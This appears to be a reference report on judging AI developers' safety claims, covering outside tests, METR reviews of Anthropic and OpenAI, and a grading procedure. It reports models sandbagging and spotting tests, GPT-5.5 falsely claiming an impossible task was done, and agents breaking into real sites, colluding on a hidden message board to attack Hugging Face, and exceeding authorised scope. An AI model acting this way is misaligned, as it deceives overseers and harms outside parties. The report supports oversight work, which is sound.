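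Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. It gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% by letting it learn that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive to do badly. The result therefore can't establish what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.

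Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave better than usual. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Test awareness would not normally explain such lies, unless the model treats the test as a game in which nothing counts.

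Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued in 2026 that system cards present alignment assessments as more reliable than they are. Apollo's sandbagging result is a good example of the difficulty, since the headline figure of 99.6% is not reassuring once the reader has seen the 52%. OpenAI published both numbers, and in its playbook it acknowledges that the second complicates the first but argues that readers are better off with both. The company also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

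Testers can try to make a test look more like ordinary use, but small clues can still reveal that it is a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR tried two ways of dealing with this problem when it tested GPT-5 in August 2025. It used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. It then asked OpenAI to answer a new "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

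The checklist makes the outside test depend partly on the developer's own claims, so if one of OpenAI's answers was wrong, METR's conclusion may be too. Readers can't examine the answers because METR redacted the exact wording and some details, although Sato says no redaction affected the conclusions. The checklist is still better than a general assurance of safety, because the developer has to give specific answers to people who understand them and can compare them with the model's behaviour.

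METR has continued to base assessments on this kind of information. In November 2025 it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, with no critical changes to architecture or training incentives. Testers cannot observe training incentives by using a model, so METR presumably relied on OpenAI for that information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a similar METR questionnaire. A mistake in an early answer could therefore affect the assessments of several later models.

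### The testers' own weaknesses

Few experts know both a dangerous field and how to get the best out of a model, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. AISI, one of the larger testers, reported in May 2024 that its technical team had just over 30 researchers. A small team has to choose which models and dangers to examine. A tester that depends on invitations may also hesitate to offend the company that decides whether to invite it again, though none of the three cases above shows that this happened.

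Testers also make mistakes. In July 2026 the cybersecurity firm Irregular ran hacking exercises on OpenAI models. It told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, and they did. OpenAI (2026) says that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Related incidents in the same environment involved models from other developers.

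AISI had its own incident that month. It had deliberately given models internet access to download tools, but had not clearly told them what else they could do with it. AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

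These incidents are mainly a safety problem, but they can also inflate test scores. If a model can reach the internet when the testers think it can't, it may look up an answer, and they will record the result as skill. Yet Irregular reported its error to OpenAI, and AISI published an account of its own error. Both are statements against interest, and a tester with poor monitoring might have had the same accident without finding out.

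### What developers offer and what testers ask for

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outside assessor can repeat or review the developer's own tests, try to reach the same conclusion by different methods, or lend expertise the developer lacks. Repeating a test can confirm a score, and using a different method can challenge the conclusion drawn from it. Lending expertise improves the developer's work but gives outsiders no separate check on it.

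Developers and testers agree on much of the method. OpenAI wants outside reports to describe the model version, harness, budget and safeguards, and to explain how the testers looked for cheating and evaluation awareness. METR and AISI already publish much of this. OpenAI also asks testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI sells Codex, so the request serves its interests, but a better harness also makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

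They differ more over access. The Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers may involve them when, and as deeply as, is most likely to be useful. OpenAI by default supplies models intended for the public and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. In both cases the developer largely decides what is necessary.

METR wants evidence that testing a finished model can't provide. It asks developers to help it examine what went wrong inside the company and whether training may have hidden signs of worse misalignment. It also wants to know whether AI agents working there could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of new models. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model is simply getting better at evading its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires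 deep access to internal systems.

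## Outside reviews of a company's internal evidence

METR has had some of this deeper access since 2025, mostly at Anthropic. In an outside review, it judges whether a developer's unpublished records support its argument about risk. METR can check some claims about internal practice this way, but the company supplies the records, and the company's agreement with METR determines how much the public may read.

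### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as poisoning its successors' training data, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

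METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind the company's conclusion that Opus 4 had not passed its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, but METR had been able to interview only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview does little to rule out a false answer.

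Anthropic got one answer wrong at first, or at least gave it too confidently. It said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This counts as an error in Anthropic's record, but the same error would have gone unrecorded at a company whose answers nobody questioned.

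METR could not check everything this way. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR gives each important claim three ratings. *Adequacy of information* covers whether the company presents its evidence clearly and whether it left out something it could easily have added. *Analytical rigor* covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is suitably confident in it. *Agreement with claim* is METR's own view, which can draw on evidence from outside the report. The best rating for information and rigor is "sufficient". A flaw that adds real uncertainty lowers the rating, and a flaw is "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

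The agreement rating is similar to the Admiralty number, since both concern whether a statement is true. The Admiralty scale has no equivalent for the quality of an argument, and METR doesn't give the company a letter for reliability. An analyst who wants one has to work it out from how accurate the company's past claims have been.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very low, but it had three significant criticisms. Opus 4 might be able to hide bad goals without reasoning about them in words, and it might be able to recognise alignment tests without doing so either. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, which might be easy if the company took few precautions. METR thought these points weakened the argument but didn't overturn it, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

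An earlier draft of the review contained six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version had three significant and nine minor ones because Anthropic had fixed many of the originals, though some of the issues in the published version were new. The number of issues in a published review therefore depends on how much the company corrected in private, and is a poor measure of how good the company's first draft was.

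METR also examined how extensive the redactions were, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR found them justified. The only hidden details that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the growth in computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument depend on details they can't see.

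### Opus 4.6 and the value of a first draft

Anthropic wrote a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again gave METR an unredacted copy. This time METR published two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March revision. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. An analyst who has both reviews can record what Anthropic claimed before anyone corrected it.

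METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found weak reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came after the release, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that Anthropic's decision to release the model in February was well supported. Public use is also better evidence about some dangers than others. For example, it provides little evidence about whether the model would tamper with Anthropic's training data, because a customer's chatbot has no opportunity to do so.

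### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic published a broader risk report the same month. In one section, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so if Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, the company considered the risk low in general. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

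The crucial question on the form was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could then have reported that nobody expected the model to pass the threshold. That result couldn't support the claim that the risk is *very* low, because the staff would still have thought the odds were only slightly worse than even.

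Eleven employees chose "unlikely" at first, and five gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant flaw in how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

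METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no reason in the summaries it was shown to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even without pressure, following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey. Suppose eight of 16 people surveyed believe a model passes, which would make it look dangerous, and eight believe it fails, but two on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the first count is still eight to eight. The company then contacts only the eight who ticked "passes". The two who ticked it by mistake correct their answers, but the two who wrongly ticked "fails" don't get the chance, so the count becomes six to ten and the model looks safer than the respondents believe it is.

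The wording of the form may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the ASL-4 level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It was more concerned about whether staff could answer accurately at all, because its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt people's estimates of what AI does for their own work.

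METR found two gaps in Anthropic's argument, neither of which a better survey would have closed. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It also considered only *full* automation, although AI could greatly speed up progress by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people still decided what to study.

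These ratings come from the updated review. They are based on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the miscount, so they are more favorable on information than METR's original review was.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigor | Information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
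| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was unsure whether the conclusion followed from the premise. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Without such evidence, METR would likely have disagreed.

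Another invented calculation shows how much the months of public use could contribute. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research in some dangerous field. If it can, there is an 80% chance that someone will credibly report this within three months. If it can't, nobody will. Three months without a report then lower the probability to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%

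METR's review would be better support for "very low" than the survey was, but it arrived too late for the decision to release the model. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced by the time METR published the review on 8 May.

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the review and a general power to veto its publication, but used neither. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

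### Four companies and the silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report concerns rogue deployments, meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that, within months, such deployments could be considerably harder to shut down.

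METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. These terms gave METR more editorial independence than earlier agreements had.

However, any company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and the public would never know. As in Dye's model, readers don't know whether there was anything to disclose. If, for example, six companies join a review, two have serious problems, and one of those two leaves, the published report will show serious problems at one company in five rather than the true one in three. Nothing suggests that a company did leave METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out.

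The participants could also redact or anonymise their information. METR noted redactions in the report only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

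METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report can't be used to rank them. METR disclosed all these compromises even though they make its work look less rigorous, so the disclosure is a statement against interest.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's most detailed investigation of a single company ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

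Anthropic gave METR access to many of its records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring acceleration collected and analysed data for METR and commented on the findings. Their help was valuable, but it made METR dependent on Anthropic for part of the analysis. According to The Indian Express, METR acknowledged that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic refused a few of its requests.

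The main result uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

It estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year (an invented figure), it now rises by about 19, with anything from 15 to 28 reasonably compatible with the data. By this estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace.

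METR also gave a broader range, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Mowshowitz calls this range a confidence interval, but METR presents it as a judgement. It is wider than the statistical interval because a precise benchmark calculation can still measure the wrong thing.

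METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR warned that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The ratio would also be too high if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

Outsiders can check only part of the calculation, because it relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training the last of these in September or October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the usual rate. With the unreleased models included, progress is still accelerating. If Anthropic eventually sells these models, outsiders could test whether their scores fit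 the trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. This attribution is harder to support than the benchmark trend, since a rising score doesn't show what raised it. METR relied partly on interviews and informal polls. In the polls, staff who used the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

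METR called such reports challenging to interpret, and its experience with the survey of 16 employees gave it good reason to. If staff were 12 times as productive, it would be odd for progress to have only doubled. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may be speeding up work that isn't what limits progress. METR looked for limits in computing power, data and new ideas for algorithms, and found no significant ones likely to halt progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

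METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration came mainly from AI assisting human researchers. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility when the company tried to show that risk was low by ruling out full automation.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the possible limits on progress. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, report that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

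The terms of METR's work have changed several times, though not steadily in one direction:

| Review | What a company could do to the text | What it did | What the public could learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 sabotage, October 2025 | Check it for confidential information | Changed nothing | METR described the process |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redact it or veto it | Neither | METR could announce the review beforehand and report redactions |
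| Four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Removed some details | Only redactions METR considered highly relevant, and no departures |
| Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the strongest evidence | METR reported the redactions and which findings they affected |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous as well as valuable. But a company could give the same reason for redacting details that were merely embarrassing,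 and readers can't tell which kind were removed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. According to the German translation, much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The conclusion that progress has roughly doubled is therefore more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but it isn't confirmed in the Admiralty sense, because Anthropic supplied nearly all the data and only METR has published an assessment of it.

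It is also unclear whether the finding went against Anthropic's interest. A company improving its models twice as fast might alarm regulators but also attract investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### Whether Anthropic had said the opposite

METR's finding appears to contradict Anthropic's statements in August and September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace, but they cover different periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR used data from more than three months later, including data on Models 3 and 4, which on 15 July were still in training or had not started it.

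The definitions also differ. METR estimated the total acceleration, while Anthropic was describing the part caused by AI. The total is 0.9 above the old rate. If AI accounts for 60% of that, which would fit METR's "majority", then AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 1.5 times the old rate

Even if AI caused all of the speedup, METR's central estimate is just below a doubling. The word "sustained" leaves more room for disagreement, because a few fast months may not count as sustained. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having caused a doubling, but they are also consistent with a smaller effect.

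So Anthropic's statement may have been literally true, even in November. But METR had also read the private version of the August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That criticism is about the period the report covered, so the later data can't account for it. An analyst could reasonably record Anthropic's statement as possibly correct and the public report as incomplete.

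Anthropic later published higher estimates. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. Readers of these cards would have been less surprised by METR's figure of 1.9 than those who had read only the August report.

Anthropic had made another claim about the cause in the spring, when it announced Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic based this on interviews with the people involved, which it called its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. METR's later view that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 fits this claim fairly well but does not confirm it, because METR was assessing the company's overall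 pace and not one model.

The dispute also affects one of Anthropic's promises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is her personal reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. If that analysis gives a figure for AI's share of the acceleration and defines "sustained", readers can tell whether Anthropic and METR disagree.

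### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

An outside review can also examine a past incident. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own accounts the same day.

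METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

The three accounts should not count as three independent sources. METR's *Featured Research* lists its investigation as a partnership, and an outside investigator needs OpenAI's logs to learn what happened inside OpenAI's systems. If those logs were incomplete, METR and Redwood could miss the same events as OpenAI. Hugging Face's records are a separate source for the break-in, but not for what the agents had written to each other beforehand.

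METR's conclusion about the agents' aims also needs a different grade from its count of messages. Anyone with the logs can repeat the count, but identifying the agents' aims requires interpreting what they wrote, and a second reader might interpret it differently. Such a disagreement would not make the count less reliable.

OpenAI gained something by inviting outsiders, because its account became more believable. It also gave them the opportunity to contradict it in public.

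### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside the leading developers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such access could solve a recurring problem in METR's reviews. METR learned about the training pressure on Opus 4 only because it happened to ask for details, and in the autumn of 2026 it had to request data that Anthropic could refuse to provide. An evaluator who works on site can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, or hear from an engineer that an earlier answer is out of date. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers had already worked inside Anthropic for several weeks.

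Working inside the company wouldn't settle what evaluators may publish. An embedded evaluator might learn much more, but the public might not if Anthropic could redact the findings as heavily as it redacted the November study. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill might also hold back unflattering claims, as METR did in its four-company report. Having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators would probably help, as in Gujarat.

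The pledge to embed evaluators was still unfulfilled in early November. McCandlish said that METR's study of Anthropic's pace had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so the study doesn't count as the pledge's first result. METR lists that study and the four-company pilot as its risk assessment exercises, and both lasted for a fixed period. Before recording the pledge as kept, an analyst would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see without asking, and whether they can report that the company has removed or restricted them.

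## A procedure for grading developer claims, with worked examples

An analyst who has a system card, an outside test and a METR review still has to decide how far to believe a particular sentence. The procedure below is one way to do that. It is original to this reference and has no official status. It uses the letters and numbers of the Admiralty scale, and nobody has yet tested whether different people using it would reach the same grades.

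1. Split the document into single claims.
2. Name the type of each claim: a test score, a fact about internal practice, a judgement that a danger is absent, a forecast or a promise.
3. Give the developer a letter, A to F, for its record on that type of claim.
4. Give the claim a number, 1 to 6, for its own evidence and any confirmation, and note what the developer left out.
5. Grade any outside tester separately.
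6. State what would change the grade.

### How the steps work

Splitting a statement into separate claims matters because one sentence can contain claims of very different quality. For example, an invented line from a system card reads: "Outside experts tested the model for six weeks and found no serious help with weapons, so we are confident that it is safe to release with our new safeguards." It contains a fact about the length of the testing, a test result, and two judgements, one about the model and one about the safeguards. If the experts confirm that they tested for six weeks, the reader learns nothing about the safeguards.

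A long card may contain hundreds of claims, and most are not worth grading. The analyst should pick the ones a decision depends on, preferably before looking at the evidence for them.

The letter grade depends on the developer's record on earlier claims of the same type that outsiders have checked. An A should be hard to get. Under the uniform prior used earlier for track records, a developer with no errors needs 35 checked claims before the bottom of the 95% range for its accuracy passes 90%. A developer with only two or three checked claims of a given type should get an F for that type, even if all of them were correct.

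The number depends on the claim, and the type of claim limits how good the number can be. A judgement that a danger is absent should never get a 1, because nothing can fully settle such a claim. A forecast gets a 6 if its wording is too loose for anyone to tell later whether it came true. For a promise, the number reflects only how likely the company is to keep it.

Outside testers need letters too, and a tester's letter can change with its contract, as it would have for the audit firms in Gujarat. The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose suggest good questions to ask about a tester, but published reports often don't answer them. Of the 20 reports they scored, 12 gave some information about the testers' expertise and only three about their background. Detail varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2, so an analyst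 should check each report separately.

The same researchers want evaluators to state what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model. A grade needs a similar statement so that readers know when to stop relying on it and the analyst can't as easily explain away new evidence.

### What outside work changes

In the earlier example of a safeguard against cyberattacks, the developer's assurance raised the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 58%. Suppose an outside laboratory then tests the safeguard. A working safeguard would pass this test 90% of the time, and a faulty one would pass 30% of the time. If it passes, then

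P(works | pass) = (0.90 × 0.58) / (0.90 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42) ≈ 80%

If it fails, the probability drops to about 16%. The developer's claim changed the probability by eight points, while one competent outside test raises it by 22 points or lowers it by 42.

Some outside work is worth less than this. Every row of the table starts from 58% except the second, which starts from 80%. The pass rates are invented.

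| Outside work, with a favourable result | Chance of that result if the safeguard works | Chance if it doesn't | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the released version | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Second test of the released version by an independent team | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Test of an earlier version only | 85% | 70% | 62% |
| Recalculation from the developer's own data | 95% | 90% | 59% |

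An earlier version may have passed for reasons that no longer apply, so its pass is only slightly more likely if the released safeguard works than if it doesn't. A recalculation can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it can't reveal an attack the developer never tried. The figures in the first two rows apply only if the laboratory chose its own attacks. If it used the developer's list, it could miss the same fault as the developer, and 80% would be too high.

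One good test can therefore improve a claim's number but hardly affects the developer's letter. For a developer with eight correct claims out of ten, the estimated reliability was 75%. One more correct claim raises that to 77%, and ten more raise it to 86%. The letter should change only after a run of checked claims, including some that could have gone against the company.

### Six graded claims

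The claims below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because outsiders have examined those two companies most closely. The grades don't mean that either company is less reliable than developers that publish less.

| Claim | Type | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | Test score | B3 | A later model scoring far above 62.7% with the Standard harness would lower it |
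| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Internal practice | C2 | An outsider's count from the company's code records |
| Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | Danger absent | F3 | A strong outside test of a version without safeguards |
| AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's research pace | Internal practice | C3 | A definition of "sustained" and a separate figure for AI's share |
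| GPT-5.5's safeguards were fixed | Danger absent | F3 | A retest of the launch version |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed alignment tests | Internal practice | C3 | The test results, or a release of the same model without new protections |

These grades are all provisional because nobody has chosen a list of either company's claims in advance and then tracked them. OpenAI gets a B for test scores because outsiders using matching set-ups have often got results close to its own, though it has also published figures that it soon had to correct.

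Anthropic and OpenAI both get a C for internal practice. Anthropic at first gave METR a wrong answer about training and later miscounted a staff survey, but METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies in the company's other answers about Opus 4. OpenAI has disclosed damaging facts about the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but California alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances about oversight were false.

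Neither company has enough settled cases to receive a letter grade for its judgements that a danger is absent. METR has agreed with several of Anthropic's judgements of this kind, but those concerned sabotage and automated research, not weapons.

The Astra claim needs to be split into parts. The model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness is a B1, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on games it keeps private. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to TNW, when both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning effort, the Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. So Astra didn't reach the higher score by using more computing power.

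"Saturates" is a broader claim that holds only with the Adapter, so it gets a 3, the grade for wording that fits some of the evidence but not the rest. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This doesn't count as a second confirmation, because ARC Prize produced the scores.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged (added to its main collection of software) in May. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a count, but the figure is plausible and fits METR's later view that AI was probably responsible for most of the company's acceleration. The figure also advertises Anthropic's coding tool, so it isn't a statement against interest.

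An analyst should note that the percentage measures lines of code. If staff merge nine changes of 100 lines each and Claude writes a tenth change of 9,000 lines, Claude has written 91% of the lines but only 10% of the changes. Reading "80% of the code" as 80% of the engineering work therefore goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed.

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 5.5 and weapons is the hardest of the six to check. The threshold is demanding because it concerns novel weapons, not just help with known ones, which makes the claim easier to believe. But a test of a model's knowledge does not show whether someone could build a working weapon with its help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that it remains difficult to tell how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. In 2025 several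 developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

Only Anthropic's judgement supports the claim graded F3. "We found no evidence that the model has reached the threshold" would deserve a better number than "the model has not reached the threshold", because it describes what the testers saw. The claim could move to a 2 if a skilled outside team tried hard to get such help from a version without safeguards and failed, but one clear success would move it to a 5.

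The claim about Anthropic's pace gets a 3 because it may have been true for the period it covered, and METR's higher estimate runs to a later date and includes causes other than AI. The analyst should also mark the claim as incomplete, given METR's criticism of the August risk report. The grade needs a date so that readers don't use the August grade to judge the company's pace in November.

For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the changed safeguards. The problem would have stopped the retest whether or not the new safeguards worked, so neither the missing verification nor AISI's involvement changes the probability that they work. OpenAI's narrower statement, that the launch version blocked the serious jailbreaks other testers had verified, deserves a 2.

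Finally, the explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra reached most readers third-hand. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning what its users had allowed it to do. The phrase "failed alignment tests" is already a looser description of that result.

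The claim that the model misbehaved gets a 2, because it fits what OpenAI's agents had done over the summer and is embarrassing to admit. The full claim, that OpenAI delayed the model because it misbehaved, gets only a 3. OpenAI might also have had commercial or technical reasons for the delay, and holding back a model for safety looks good for a company whose chief executive had just agreed that the industry should slow down.

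### AI assurance levels

The closest existing scheme is the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose in their paper on frontier auditing. The levels describe how much an outside audit can establish. The dates in the table are their forecasts from January 2026 and depend on investment in the necessary methods.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
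|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; use of several model versions and limited internal information | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
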